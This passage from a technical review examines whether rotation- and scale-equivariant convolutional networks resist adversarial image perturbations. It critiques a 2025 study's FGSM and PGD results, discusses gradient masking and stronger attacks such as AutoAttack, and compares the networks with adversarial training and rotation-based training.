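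| Ordinary, 10 layers | 33.20% | 11.00% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Fully equivariant, 10 layers | 73.01% | 64.96% | 37.80% | 12.46% |
| Parallel with rotation and scale, 10 layers | 75.08% | 64.82% | not given | not given |

The ten-layer fully equivariant network kept 52.37% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. At 0.10, more than three times the usual budget, its accuracy was still slightly above the 10% that random guessing would give. Wang and colleagues trained each network in their main comparison with five random seeds and report standard deviations below one percentage point, so variation between training runs can't explain a gap of 54 points.

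However, the results across the designs fit poorly with symmetry as the cause. At 0.01, the parallel network with one partly equivariant layer and the network with equivariant layers throughout differ by only 0.14 points under PGD, which is less than the variation between runs. If each equivariant layer added robustness, as Wang and colleagues argue, the fully equivariant network should have a clear lead, unless the scale branch makes up the difference.

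The weighted network's results are harder to explain. It has the same rotation and scale branches as the parallel network, but its accuracy at larger budgets fell below 15% under FGSM and almost to zero under PGD. The cascaded network did similarly badly. Wang and colleagues attribute the weighted network's failure to over-reliance on its learned weights, and the cascaded network's to redundant features. Either explanation might be right, but a small change in how the network combines its branches evidently matters more than whether those branches are equivariant.

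They also argue that symmetry makes depth beneficial, whereas extra depth often makes an ordinary network more vulnerable. In their own results, though, extra depth also raised the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD at 0.01, from 3.03% to 11.00%. The equivariant network gained more percentage points, but part of that gain may come from depth itself.

### Rotation and scale separately

To separate the effects of the two symmetries, Wang and colleagues removed branches from the parallel network and attacked each version on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The results for the ordinary network and the full parallel network match the slides' results for ten-layer networks.

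| Network | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49% | below 1% |
| Ordinary and scale branches | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| Ordinary and rotation branches | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| All three branches | 29.62% | 6.04% |

This seems to be the only published test of a scale-equivariant layer on its own against small pixel changes. But the layer runs alongside an ordinary branch, so the network as a whole is not scale-equivariant. Its advantage almost disappears when the pixel changes reach 0.04.

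Each added branch brings more feature maps as well as a symmetry. If each branch produced 32 feature maps, for example, the second layer would receive 32 in the ordinary network, 64 with two branches and 96 with three, so it would need two or three times as many weights with the added branches. The comparison lacks a network with two or three ordinary branches. If that network also reached 20% to 30% under PGD, the added width would explain the gain. If it stayed near 2.49%, symmetry or the resizing of the image would be a much better explanation.

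The scale branch needs another control, because resizing smooths an image whether or not the filters share weights across sizes. A branch with separate filters for each size would show whether sharing the weights matters.

### The reversal on corrupted images

Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C. They report accuracy at four perturbation budgets, averaged over all 19 types of corruption, but don't name the attack.

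| Network | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% |
| Cascaded | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Parallel with rotation | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% |
| Parallel with rotation and scale | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Weighted | 3.01% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10C, the network that did best on clean images does worse than the ordinary network on each of the 19 corruptions at 0.01. The parallel network with rotation alone beats the ordinary network on all 19. Adding the scale branch, which improved accuracy on clean images, lowers accuracy on the corrupted images from 13.59% to 2.95%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the text that the combined network does not do well on this dataset, but their abstract lists CIFAR-10C among the datasets on which their models "consistently improve adversarial robustness".

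Some individual results are hard to reconcile with those on the original images. Changing an image's brightness usually leaves it easy to recognise, yet the combined network scores only 8.38% on the brightness-altered images at 0.01, whereas its ten-layer version kept 64.82% under PGD on the originals. The ordinary network scores 14.79% on the same altered images, more than the 11.00% its ten-layer version kept on the originals.

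Wang and colleagues don't give the depth of the networks in this test. They may have used different networks, a different attack or a different input scale, in which case the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. But if the set-up was the same, the combined network lost its robustness after a mild change to the images. A real increase in the distance to the nearest adversarial example should survive such a change.

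On two example images, the parallel network also tolerated larger perturbations than the ordinary one, 0.44 compared with 0.16 and 0.15 compared with 0.05. The metric is the largest perturbation that leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the smallest perturbation that changes it. The two can differ because a prediction may stay the same after a large perturbation in one direction but change after a tiny one in another.

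### Controls and settings that are missing

The paper's text and tables don't report clean accuracies, which would help separate robustness from general quality as a classifier, but the FGSM results allow a partial check. The ten-layer ordinary network got 33.20% right under FGSM, and an attack practically never raises accuracy, so its clean accuracy must have been at least that high. Its 11.00% under PGD is therefore at most a third of its clean accuracy. The fully equivariant network kept at least 65% of its clean accuracy under PGD, because clean accuracy can't exceed 100%. Differences in clean accuracy alone therefore can't explain the gap between the two networks under PGD.

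More seriously, Wang and colleagues give no parameter counts, so their equivariant networks may be much wider than the ordinary ones. Given Mądry and colleagues' finding about width, this could explain some of the gain under FGSM. But width alone is unlikely to have raised accuracy under PGD from 11% to 65%.

The networks may differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues mention batch normalisation and max-pooling for the fully equivariant blocks, but they describe the ordinary network only by its number of convolutional layers. If the ordinary network lacked either component, that could also affect the difference in robustness. A good control would be the equivariant network with only its p4 convolutions replaced by ordinary ones.

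Wang and colleagues also don't give the scale of the inputs, so the size of the perturbation budgets is unclear. Many training programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack adds 0.01 after this step, the original pixel value changes by about 0.0025, less than one brightness level. The comparison between the two networks would still be fair if both used the same scale, but the budgets would be about four times smaller than they appear, and the scores would not be comparable with those from other studies.

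The paper also doesn't give the number of PGD steps or restarts. PGD was stronger than FGSM in all the reported comparisons, so it improved on a single-step attack, but this doesn't show that it came close to finding the worst-case perturbations. The paper links to a code repository, which might settle some of these points.

Besides the small datasets and unmeasured computation, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only local bounds on the gradient and that they tested only common norm-bounded attacks. They also write that they use equivariant layers only in the early stages of the network, which is true of the mixed designs but not of the fully equivariant one.

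### Other tests of equivariant networks

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) come closest to an independent check in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, a study of training on rotated images that included G-CNNs. They attacked ordinary networks and G-CNNs with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and plotted the share of predictions that the attack left unchanged at each perturbation budget. They describe the plots for the two kinds of network as very similar.

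Kamath and colleagues were comparing trends and give no figures for the G-CNNs. Still, their ordinary VGG16 lost almost all of its accuracy at 8/255. A G-CNN that kept about half of its accuracy at that budget, as the fully equivariant network of Wang and colleagues did, would have had a visibly different plot. The comparison only loosely supports Dumont and colleagues' negative result, because the G-CNN that Kamath and colleagues used on MNIST did not pool over orientations.

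Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence on the other side in *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*. They trained networks to sort telescope images into ten types of galaxy. Galaxies have no natural upright position, so the symmetry suits this task better than it suits classifying photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers compared an ordinary network with networks equivariant to N evenly spaced rotations, with and without reflections, all trained with the same random rotations, shifts and crops.

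The networks were tested with a one-pixel attack, which can change a single pixel by any amount. A genetic algorithm starts with 400 candidate changes and improves them over 200 generations, using the network's outputs to choose between them. The table gives the percentage of the 3,542 test images for which the attack found a successful change.

| Symmetry | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
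|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations only | 3.60% | 1.90% | 1.90% | 2.35% | 3.15% |
| Rotations and reflections | 2.20% | 1.75% | 2.05% | 2.31% | not tested |

The network with N = 1 and no reflections is a useful control. It uses the same software and general design as the other equivariant networks but adds no symmetry, because its only "rotation" leaves the image unchanged. The attack succeeded on 3.60% of images for both this network and the ordinary one. With half-turn symmetry, the number of vulnerable images fell from about 128 to 67, a drop too large to be explained by the choice of test images. With N = 16 and no reflections, it fell only to about 112, which could easily be chance.

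From N = 4 upwards, vulnerability increased with the number of rotations, although Pandya and colleagues had expected more symmetry to bring more robustness. Accuracy on unaltered galaxies still generally improved. Variation between training runs could also have affected the attack results, and they don't report those results for repeated runs.

The genetic search doesn't use the network's gradients, so misleading gradients are an unlikely explanation for these results. But the search is random and finds adversarial examples for fewer than 4% of images, and a failed search doesn't prove that no single-pixel change would work. The result also has limited relevance to the usual ℓ∞ attack. Most attacks in this field succeed by accumulating small changes over thousands of inputs, which a one-pixel attack can't do.

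The same study found much larger differences under random noise. With noise at 50% of the signal, the network with 16 rotations and reflections was 89.67% accurate and the ordinary one 66.43%. But the network with N = 1 also beat the ordinary one on clean images and with 25% noise. Pandya and colleagues take this as a sign that even a minimal equivariance constraint helps. With N = 1, however, the network is equivariant only to the identity transformation, which imposes no constraint. Another difference between the implementations, such as the number of channels, is more likely to be responsible, and it may also contribute to the advantage of the networks with larger N under noise.

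*Enhanced Robustness by Symmetry Enforcement*, an earlier paper by Wang, Ghimire and colleagues from the same group as the 2025 study, gives a CIFAR-100 network a rotation-equivariant layer and a layer that pools features over regions of several sizes. The network was more accurate than an ordinary one on randomly perturbed and randomly rotated images, although the paper reports that its accuracy on the test set fluctuated during training. The paper contains no adversarial test.

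No independent replication of the 2025 results seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest recent work, *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026), tests a quantum classifier instead of a convolutional network. It uses transferred attacks, in which images are altered using the gradients of a non-quantum model and then given to the quantum one. An attack made for another network can easily miss the weaknesses of its target, so even strong robustness to these attacks would be weak evidence that a G-CNN can withstand direct ones.

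### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that Dumont and colleagues' attacks were too strong to reveal a difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ten-layer equivariant network's lead under PGD shrinks from 54 points at a perturbation budget of 0.01 to 12 points at 0.10. At a still larger budget, both networks would fail completely, and DeepFool keeps changing the input until the network misclassifies it.

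This explanation works less well for FGSM. At a budget of 0.10, FGSM left the ten-layer equivariant network with 44.93% accuracy and the ordinary one with 12.93%. Dumont and colleagues would have needed a budget well above 0.10 to fool a similarly robust G-CNN almost completely. Changes that large are plainly visible in a photograph, but such budgets are common on MNIST, so Dumont and colleagues may have used one. If they didn't, their equivariant networks were much less robust than those of Wang and colleagues.

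Differences between the architectures might matter. Dumont and colleagues used a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and matched the parameter counts of the equivariant and ordinary versions. Wang and colleagues used shallower networks, and the widths of their versions may differ. The earlier G-CNN was also equivariant to reflections, but it's hard to see why that would remove a large benefit from rotation equivariance. The scale branch can't explain the disagreement, because the fully equivariant network doesn't have one.

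Dumont and colleagues considered only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, while Wang and colleagues report accuracy over all images. The comparison of FGSM and PGD scores above shows that a large gap between their results would remain after correcting for this difference.

The ordinary networks in the 2025 study perform much as expected. The ten-layer one has almost no accuracy left under PGD at 0.05, much like Kamath and colleagues' VGG16 at 8/255. The equivariant networks' results, however, do not match earlier work. Either these networks contain some feature that the earlier G-CNNs lacked, or the attack worked less well on them, for example because of gradient masking.

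Pooling is one feature that could differ. The abstract of a talk in Caltech's *Mathematics & Machine Learning Seminar* argues that the usual pooling makes both ordinary CNNs and G-CNNs too invariant, which leaves them open to adversarial attack. For example, taking the maximum over four orientations keeps one response and discards the other three, so quite different inputs can produce the same features. The talk instead proposes the G-triple correlation, which is designed to remove the effect of the rotation while keeping more of the other information. If so, robustness could depend as much on how a network becomes invariant as on whether it does. But this argument does not support the 2025 gains, because it implies that standard G-CNNs are vulnerable too.

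A fairly small experiment could settle much of the disagreement by attacking Dumont and colleagues' matched pair of CIFAR-10 networks with many-step PGD, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.03 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. A third network, with the same layout as the parallel design but only ordinary branches, would test the effect of width. If symmetry adds 50 points at a budget of 0.01, one training run per network should be enough to make the effect obvious.

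## Whether the measured gains hold under stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues attacked their equivariant networks only with FGSM and PGD. Both attacks follow gradients, and even when both fail on an image, there may be an adversarial example nearby that the gradients don't point to. When other researchers re-tested dozens of published defences with stronger attacks, many lost most of their apparent robustness. One of these, a 2024 defence that shows a network each image at several resolutions, resembles the multi-scale designs in the 2025 study. The 2025 results pass the standard checks that can be applied to them, but the most informative checks are missing.

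### How a gradient can mislead an attack

Suppose a classifier has a single input t, which is 0 for the unaltered image. An attacker may change t by up to 0.031 in either direction. The margin of the correct class is 1 everywhere up to t = 0.020, then falls linearly to −1 at t = 0.022 and stays there. Every t above 0.021 that the attacker can reach is therefore an adversarial example.

At t = 0 the slope is zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. If they start at the image, both leave the input unchanged, and the test counts the image as robust. If the margin had instead fallen steadily from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 0.021, the nearest error would be just as close, but FGSM would find it in one step. This is called gradient masking, where a change in the gradient hides an error from the attack without moving it farther from the image.

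A slight slope in the wrong direction has the same effect. If the margin is 1 + t up to the drop, an attacker who follows the gradient moves left, away from the drop, and stops at t = −0.031, where the margin is still 0.969.

Random guessing works with one input, because about one guess in six lands beyond 0.021, but it usually fails with thousands of inputs. If an error required 20 inputs to be in such a range at once, fewer than one guess in a thousand trillion would succeed.

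### Which sources of masking could affect an equivariant network

Very confident outputs can hide the gradient. The usual loss converts the scores z into probabilities p, and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

where y is the correct class. When p_y is almost 1, every factor in front of a score's gradient is almost 0, and the computer may round the result to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single prediction or moving any adversarial example.

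Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. The network's accuracy was 79.67% under PGD with the ordinary loss, but 41.16% under PGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

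Any classifier can become confident enough to saturate, and rotation symmetry does not prevent this. A p4 network that passes more feature maps to its last layer may produce larger scores than an ordinary network.

Rounding, which produced Goodfellow's staircase, is a less likely problem. Resizing by interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones, which doesn't create a staircase, so gradients pass through normally if the resizing happens inside the network. Randomness can also mislead an attack, because the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next, but Wang and colleagues describe no random step in their networks.

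The remaining source is a very rough loss surface. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined an extreme case, k-Winners-Take-All. This activation function keeps the k largest responses in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which responses are kept. When they moved an image in a random direction by no more than 0.1%, the margin stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed almost constant again, much as in the example with one input.

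Taking the maximum over orientations or neighbouring positions has a similar but much milder effect. The maximum is continuous, but its gradient passes only through the largest response. Suppose two orientations give responses of 1.00 and 0.95 that depend on different pixels, and the budget allows the attacker to lower each by 0.30. FGSM changes only the pixels behind the larger response, so the maximum falls to 0.95. PGD lowers the first response until the second is larger, then lowers both, eventually bringing the maximum down to 0.70. A network with a lot of pooling can therefore look robust under FGSM, and also under PGD if it runs for too few steps.

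### What happened to other defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented, without proof, as robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that mislead the attack. Attacks designed to get around this cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the seventh. The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

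Researchers responded by testing new defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two similar conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tried an adaptive attack. The accuracy of an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, so adding the activation function had made adversarial training less effective. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they aren't a random sample, but Tramèr and colleagues chose them before knowing how the attacks would turn out.

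Adaptive attacks take expert work. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that anyone can run without tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and returning to the best point found so far. One of these uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a targeted form of

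DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and its rivals score 8 and 5, this gives −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 1,000 still gives −0.4, so a confident network can't hide its gradient just by having large scores. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the scores in the right direction.

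Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than in the original paper for all but one network. It dropped by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under the version of PGD that uses the ordinary loss, but 0.00% under the version that uses the DLR loss.

AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. One k-Winners-Take-All network kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Square Attack was the most effective of the four attacks it combines. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced the accuracy of a similar network to almost zero.

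### A defence built on several resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robustness close to the best published results without any adversarial training. Its network receives each CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with the smaller copies enlarged to full size and all four stacked as twelve colour channels. Each copy also gets random noise, a small random shift and slight changes in contrast and colour. This network has no built-in scale symmetry because it has separate first-layer weights for each copy, whereas Wang and colleagues' scale branch shares its filters across image sizes.

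The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that after an attack on the final prediction, most earlier layers still predict the right class. They trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule they call CrossMax. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate by being very confident. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers and takes, for example, the third-highest value for each class, so an attacker gains little by fooling only one or two layers.

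Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best combination of three such networks kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. The multi-resolution input alone, without CrossMax, gave 41.44% and 25.00%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so they have a standard error of around four points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also considered gradient masking and concluded from tests of CrossMax's separate steps that it was very unlikely.

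Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, came to the opposite conclusion. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they switched off the randomness. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so it can't give a reliable robustness score.

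CrossMax was the other cause, because it takes each class's result from a single layer's score, and that layer changes as the attacker alters the pixels. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked the simplified network, and then tested the original network on the altered images. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs, for the version of the defence whose code was public.

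| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack by way of the simplified network | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Full adaptive attack, as first published | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Full adaptive attack, corrected | 11% | 14% |

The first published result of the full attack was wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change therefore grew from 8/255 after one round to about 15.8/255 after two, and could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published corrected figures. Each round stayed within the budget, so the error should not affect the rows for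 PGD and the simplified network.

Fort, the defence's designer, also attacked a stronger version of it within the proper budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100. That is better than Zhang and colleagues' 14% but far below the original 48%. Fort adds that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. A lecture audience shown two altered images and asked to choose from a short list of classes mostly agreed with the network's "wrong" answers. Two images are too few to show how often this happens.

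The defence seems to keep some robustness on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would score 1%, but its 11% on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing would score. Wang and colleagues' networks don't use randomness or CrossMax, the main causes of the overestimate, so the same problem needn't affect them. But the case weakens the argument that processing an image at several sizes makes a network hard to fool. Zhang and colleagues could reliably lower the network's accuracy once a plain average had replaced CrossMax, even though the network still processed every image at several resolutions.

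### Checking the 2025 results

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a network's gradients are misleading an attack. The table applies them to Wang and colleagues' results for the ten-layer fully equivariant network on CIFAR-10.

| Warning sign | Published results |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | Absent: PGD beats FGSM at every budget |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Not tested |
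| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | Not tested: 12.46% remains at 0.10, the largest budget |
| Random changes find errors that gradients miss | Not tested |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attack | Absent: accuracy under PGD falls steadily from 64.96% to 12.46% |

Two of the signs are clearly absent, which is evidence against gradient masking but isn't conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that checking for the five signs doesn't detect some cases of masking, so even a network that shows none of them may have misleading gradients. NeurIPS, another leading conference, accepted the paper by Wang and colleagues in 2025, but peer review isn't conclusive either. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had also passed review at comparable conferences.

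PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, by 8 points at a budget of 0.01, 15 at 0.03, 22 at 0.05 and 32 at 0.10. The gap at 0.03 isn't suspicious, since Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a gap of about 10 points at 8/255. But the two attacks normally use the same loss, so saturated outputs would weaken both and might not show up in the gap. Pooling would weaken FGSM more than PGD, which could produce a growing gap like this one, but it would also weaken PGD if PGD took too few steps. Wang and colleagues don't give the step size, which matters as much as the number of steps. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off early, often below the value a better step size would reach.

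The 12.46% accuracy left at a budget of 0.10 is harder to interpret. On a 0 to 1 scale, 0.10 is about 25 brightness levels. When another defence kept some accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 25/255, Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that its designers' attacks were too weak. Such a result doesn't prove that the attacks were weak, because better-than-chance accuracy on a test set with equal classes only becomes impossible at a budget of 0.5, when an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. Wang and colleagues may also have applied their budgets to rescaled inputs, in which case 0.10 would be only about six brightness levels and 12.46% would not be suspicious.

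The same figure helps rule out the simplest kind of masking, where an image's gradient is exactly zero. If PGD starts from the image itself, it never moves, whatever the budget, so the image would still count as correct at 0.10. At most 12.46% of the test images can therefore be stuck in this way, and zero gradients can't explain at least 52 of the 64.96 points at 0.01. This limit doesn't hold if PGD started from random points, because a larger budget could then move it out of the flat region. The figure also doesn't rule out gradients that are nonzero but misleading.

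Saturation could explain why the parallel network with rotation and scale branches kept so little accuracy under attack on corrupted images. Corruption usually makes a classifier less confident. If high confidence had been masking the gradient on clean images, corruption would restore the gradient and the attack would work. However, a difference in set-up between the two tests would also explain the results, without any masking.

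Results for other defences give some idea of how the gains might hold up under a stronger attack. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 3 points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. A similar drop would leave almost all of the equivariant network's 54-point lead over the ordinary network at 0.01. Even a 30-point drop would leave it at about 35%, compared with at most 11% for the ordinary network. However, Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences not based on adversarial training have been "broken without exception". That is a good reason to doubt the size of the 2025 gain, though it isn't evidence that these particular networks mask their gradients.

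Square Attack would be a useful test by itself because it is usually weaker than an attack with good gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' network, it left 53.10% accuracy, while each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks left less than 45%. If Square Attack left the ten-layer equivariant network with less than the 64.96% accuracy it had under PGD at 0.01, PGD must have missed adversarial examples. A higher accuracy would be normal for a network without gradient masking, and the full AutoAttack score would then show how much of the gain remains.

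## Comparison with adversarial training and data augmentation

Under PGD, an adversarially trained network did slightly better than the fully equivariant network of Wang and colleagues, and the best adversarially trained networks do far better than both. An ordinary network can also match or exceed an equivariant network's worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts if its training penalises changes in its scores, even though rotations and shifts should suit an equivariant architecture better than pixel changes do.

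### The adversarially trained baseline

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare their ten-layer fully equivariant network, trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a standard convolutional network trained on PGD examples.

| Budget | FGSM, adversarially trained | FGSM, equivariant | PGD, adversarially trained | PGD, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74–75% | 73.01% | 67.0% | 64.96% |
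| 0.03 | 66.1% | 67.09% | 54.0% | 52.37% |
| 0.05 | 57.3% | 60.23% | 42.1% | 37.80% |

The adversarially trained network was also more accurate under PGD at 0.02, with 60.4% against 58.87% for the equivariant network. Wang and colleagues describe their equivariant network as superior under FGSM and competitive under PGD. It led under FGSM at 0.03 and 0.05, but not at 0.01. The FGSM lead means little because an attacker can choose PGD, the stronger attack. At 0.05, accuracy was 15 points lower under PGD than under FGSM for the adversarially trained network and 22 points lower for the equivariant one.

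Under PGD at 0.01, the ordinary ten-layer network kept 11.00% accuracy without any defence. Adversarial training raised this to 67.0% and symmetry to 64.96%. If PGD came equally close to the worst case on both defended networks, symmetry supplied about 96% of the benefit of adversarial training without using adversarial examples. However, defences can differ widely in how much accuracy they lose under a stronger attack. AutoAttack took only 3 points from Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but far more from many other defences. If a stronger attack took 3 points from the adversarially trained network here and 20 from the equivariant one, the gap at 0.01 would grow from 2 points to 19.

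The baseline's score is a little higher than expected. It falls by 5.7 points between 0.03 and 0.04, so it should be about 53% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' wide network scored 50.0% at that budget under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Training recipes have improved since 2017, which may explain why a plain convolutional network did better. A weak attack could also explain it, and would inflate both networks' scores in the table. The appendix doesn't give the baseline's training budget or clean accuracy, either of which would help decide between these explanations.

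### The best adversarially trained networks

The best adversarially trained networks are far more robust than a plain convolutional network. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 was a network from 2024 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The equivariant network's 52.37% is about 21 points lower, even though it was tested with a weaker attack and slightly smaller perturbations.

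The two networks differed greatly in size and training data. The leaderboard's network is a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers and 16 times the basic width. Adding up its filters gives about 366 million weights, some 140 times as many as in the G-CNN that Dumont and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Its training also used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set. The 21-point gap therefore doesn't compare adversarial training with symmetry at equal size and training data. Pan and Yao's ResNet-18 is a better guide to how a smaller network performs. It reached 50.49% under AutoAttack, close to the equivariant network's score under PGD.

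Scaling up, given enough computing power, has also raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, from 87% in 2017 to 93.68% for the top network. That is slightly above the 93.41% of Edixhoven and colleagues' exact p4 network, which had no adversarial training. An ordinary network with 366 million weights and the same synthetic images would probably do better still on clean images, so adversarial training presumably still lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

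### Training against rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how well training alone defends against an attacker who moves the image. The attacker may rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30° and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction, with black pixels filling the gaps. Since the attacker chooses only an angle and two shifts, it can search a grid of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 versions of every image.

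Gradients work poorly in this search. An ordinary network's accuracy was 92.62% on clean images, 60.93% after one random transformation and 2.80% after the worst transformation in the grid for each image. A gradient attack with 200 steps reduced accuracy only to 62.69%, no better than one random transformation, while trying ten random transformations and keeping the worst reduced it to 20.13%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks where a gradient attack can get stuck.

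They turned this last attack into a training method by applying ten random transformations to each training image and updating the weights on the version with the highest loss. They also tried voting, in which the network classifies several copies of a test image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image's width, and returns the most common label. In the table, "wider range" means training used rotations up to 40° and shifts up to four pixels, while the attack stayed the same.

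| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against the grid | Against the grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 2.80% | 7.85% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 58.90% | 69.65% |
| Worst of ten | 91.34% | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| Worst of ten, wider range | 91.00% | 71.15% | 81.52% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes | 80.21% | 6.02% | not given |

Plain augmentation provides most of the robustness gain on CIFAR-10, but Engstrom and colleagues found that it barely helped on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy against the grid of rotations and translations from 31.42% to 32.90% and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Worst-of-ten training reached 52.76% against the grid with no loss of clean accuracy, and voting raised the best result to 56%.

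In the last row of the table, training against pixel changes gave hardly any protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it made the network much more vulnerable to them, with 1.20% accuracy against the grid compared with 26.02% for ordinary training. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone. A network trained against pixel changes therefore still lacks robustness to rotations and shifts, which a suitable architecture might provide.

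### Equivariant networks against a penalty in training

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used the same ranges and the same 775-version grid to compare trained invariance with built-in symmetry. Their training method adds a penalty for any change in the class scores f when the image x moves to x′:

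minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x′), y) + λ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ]

The first term penalizes misclassifying the moved image. The second penalizes differences between the scores on the original and moved images, and λ sets its weight. In the stronger version, x′ is chosen from ten randomly transformed images as the one whose scores differ most from the original's. A version that needs less computation draws a single random x′ for the second term and computes the first term on the original image.

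They applied these penalties to an ordinary 32-layer ResNet and compared it mainly with a 44-layer G-CNN that is equivariant to 90-degree rotations and reflections and was trained without a penalty. They ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
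| G-CNN | 93.39% | 16.85% | 96.07% | 25.12% |
| Ordinary, random rotations | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| G-CNN, random rotations | 93.08% | 71.64% | 95.05% | 84.9% |
| Ordinary, random penalty | 87.80% | 71.60% | 96.34% | 90.51% |
| Ordinary, worst-of-ten penalty | 90.53% | 77.06% | 96.53% | 92.55% |

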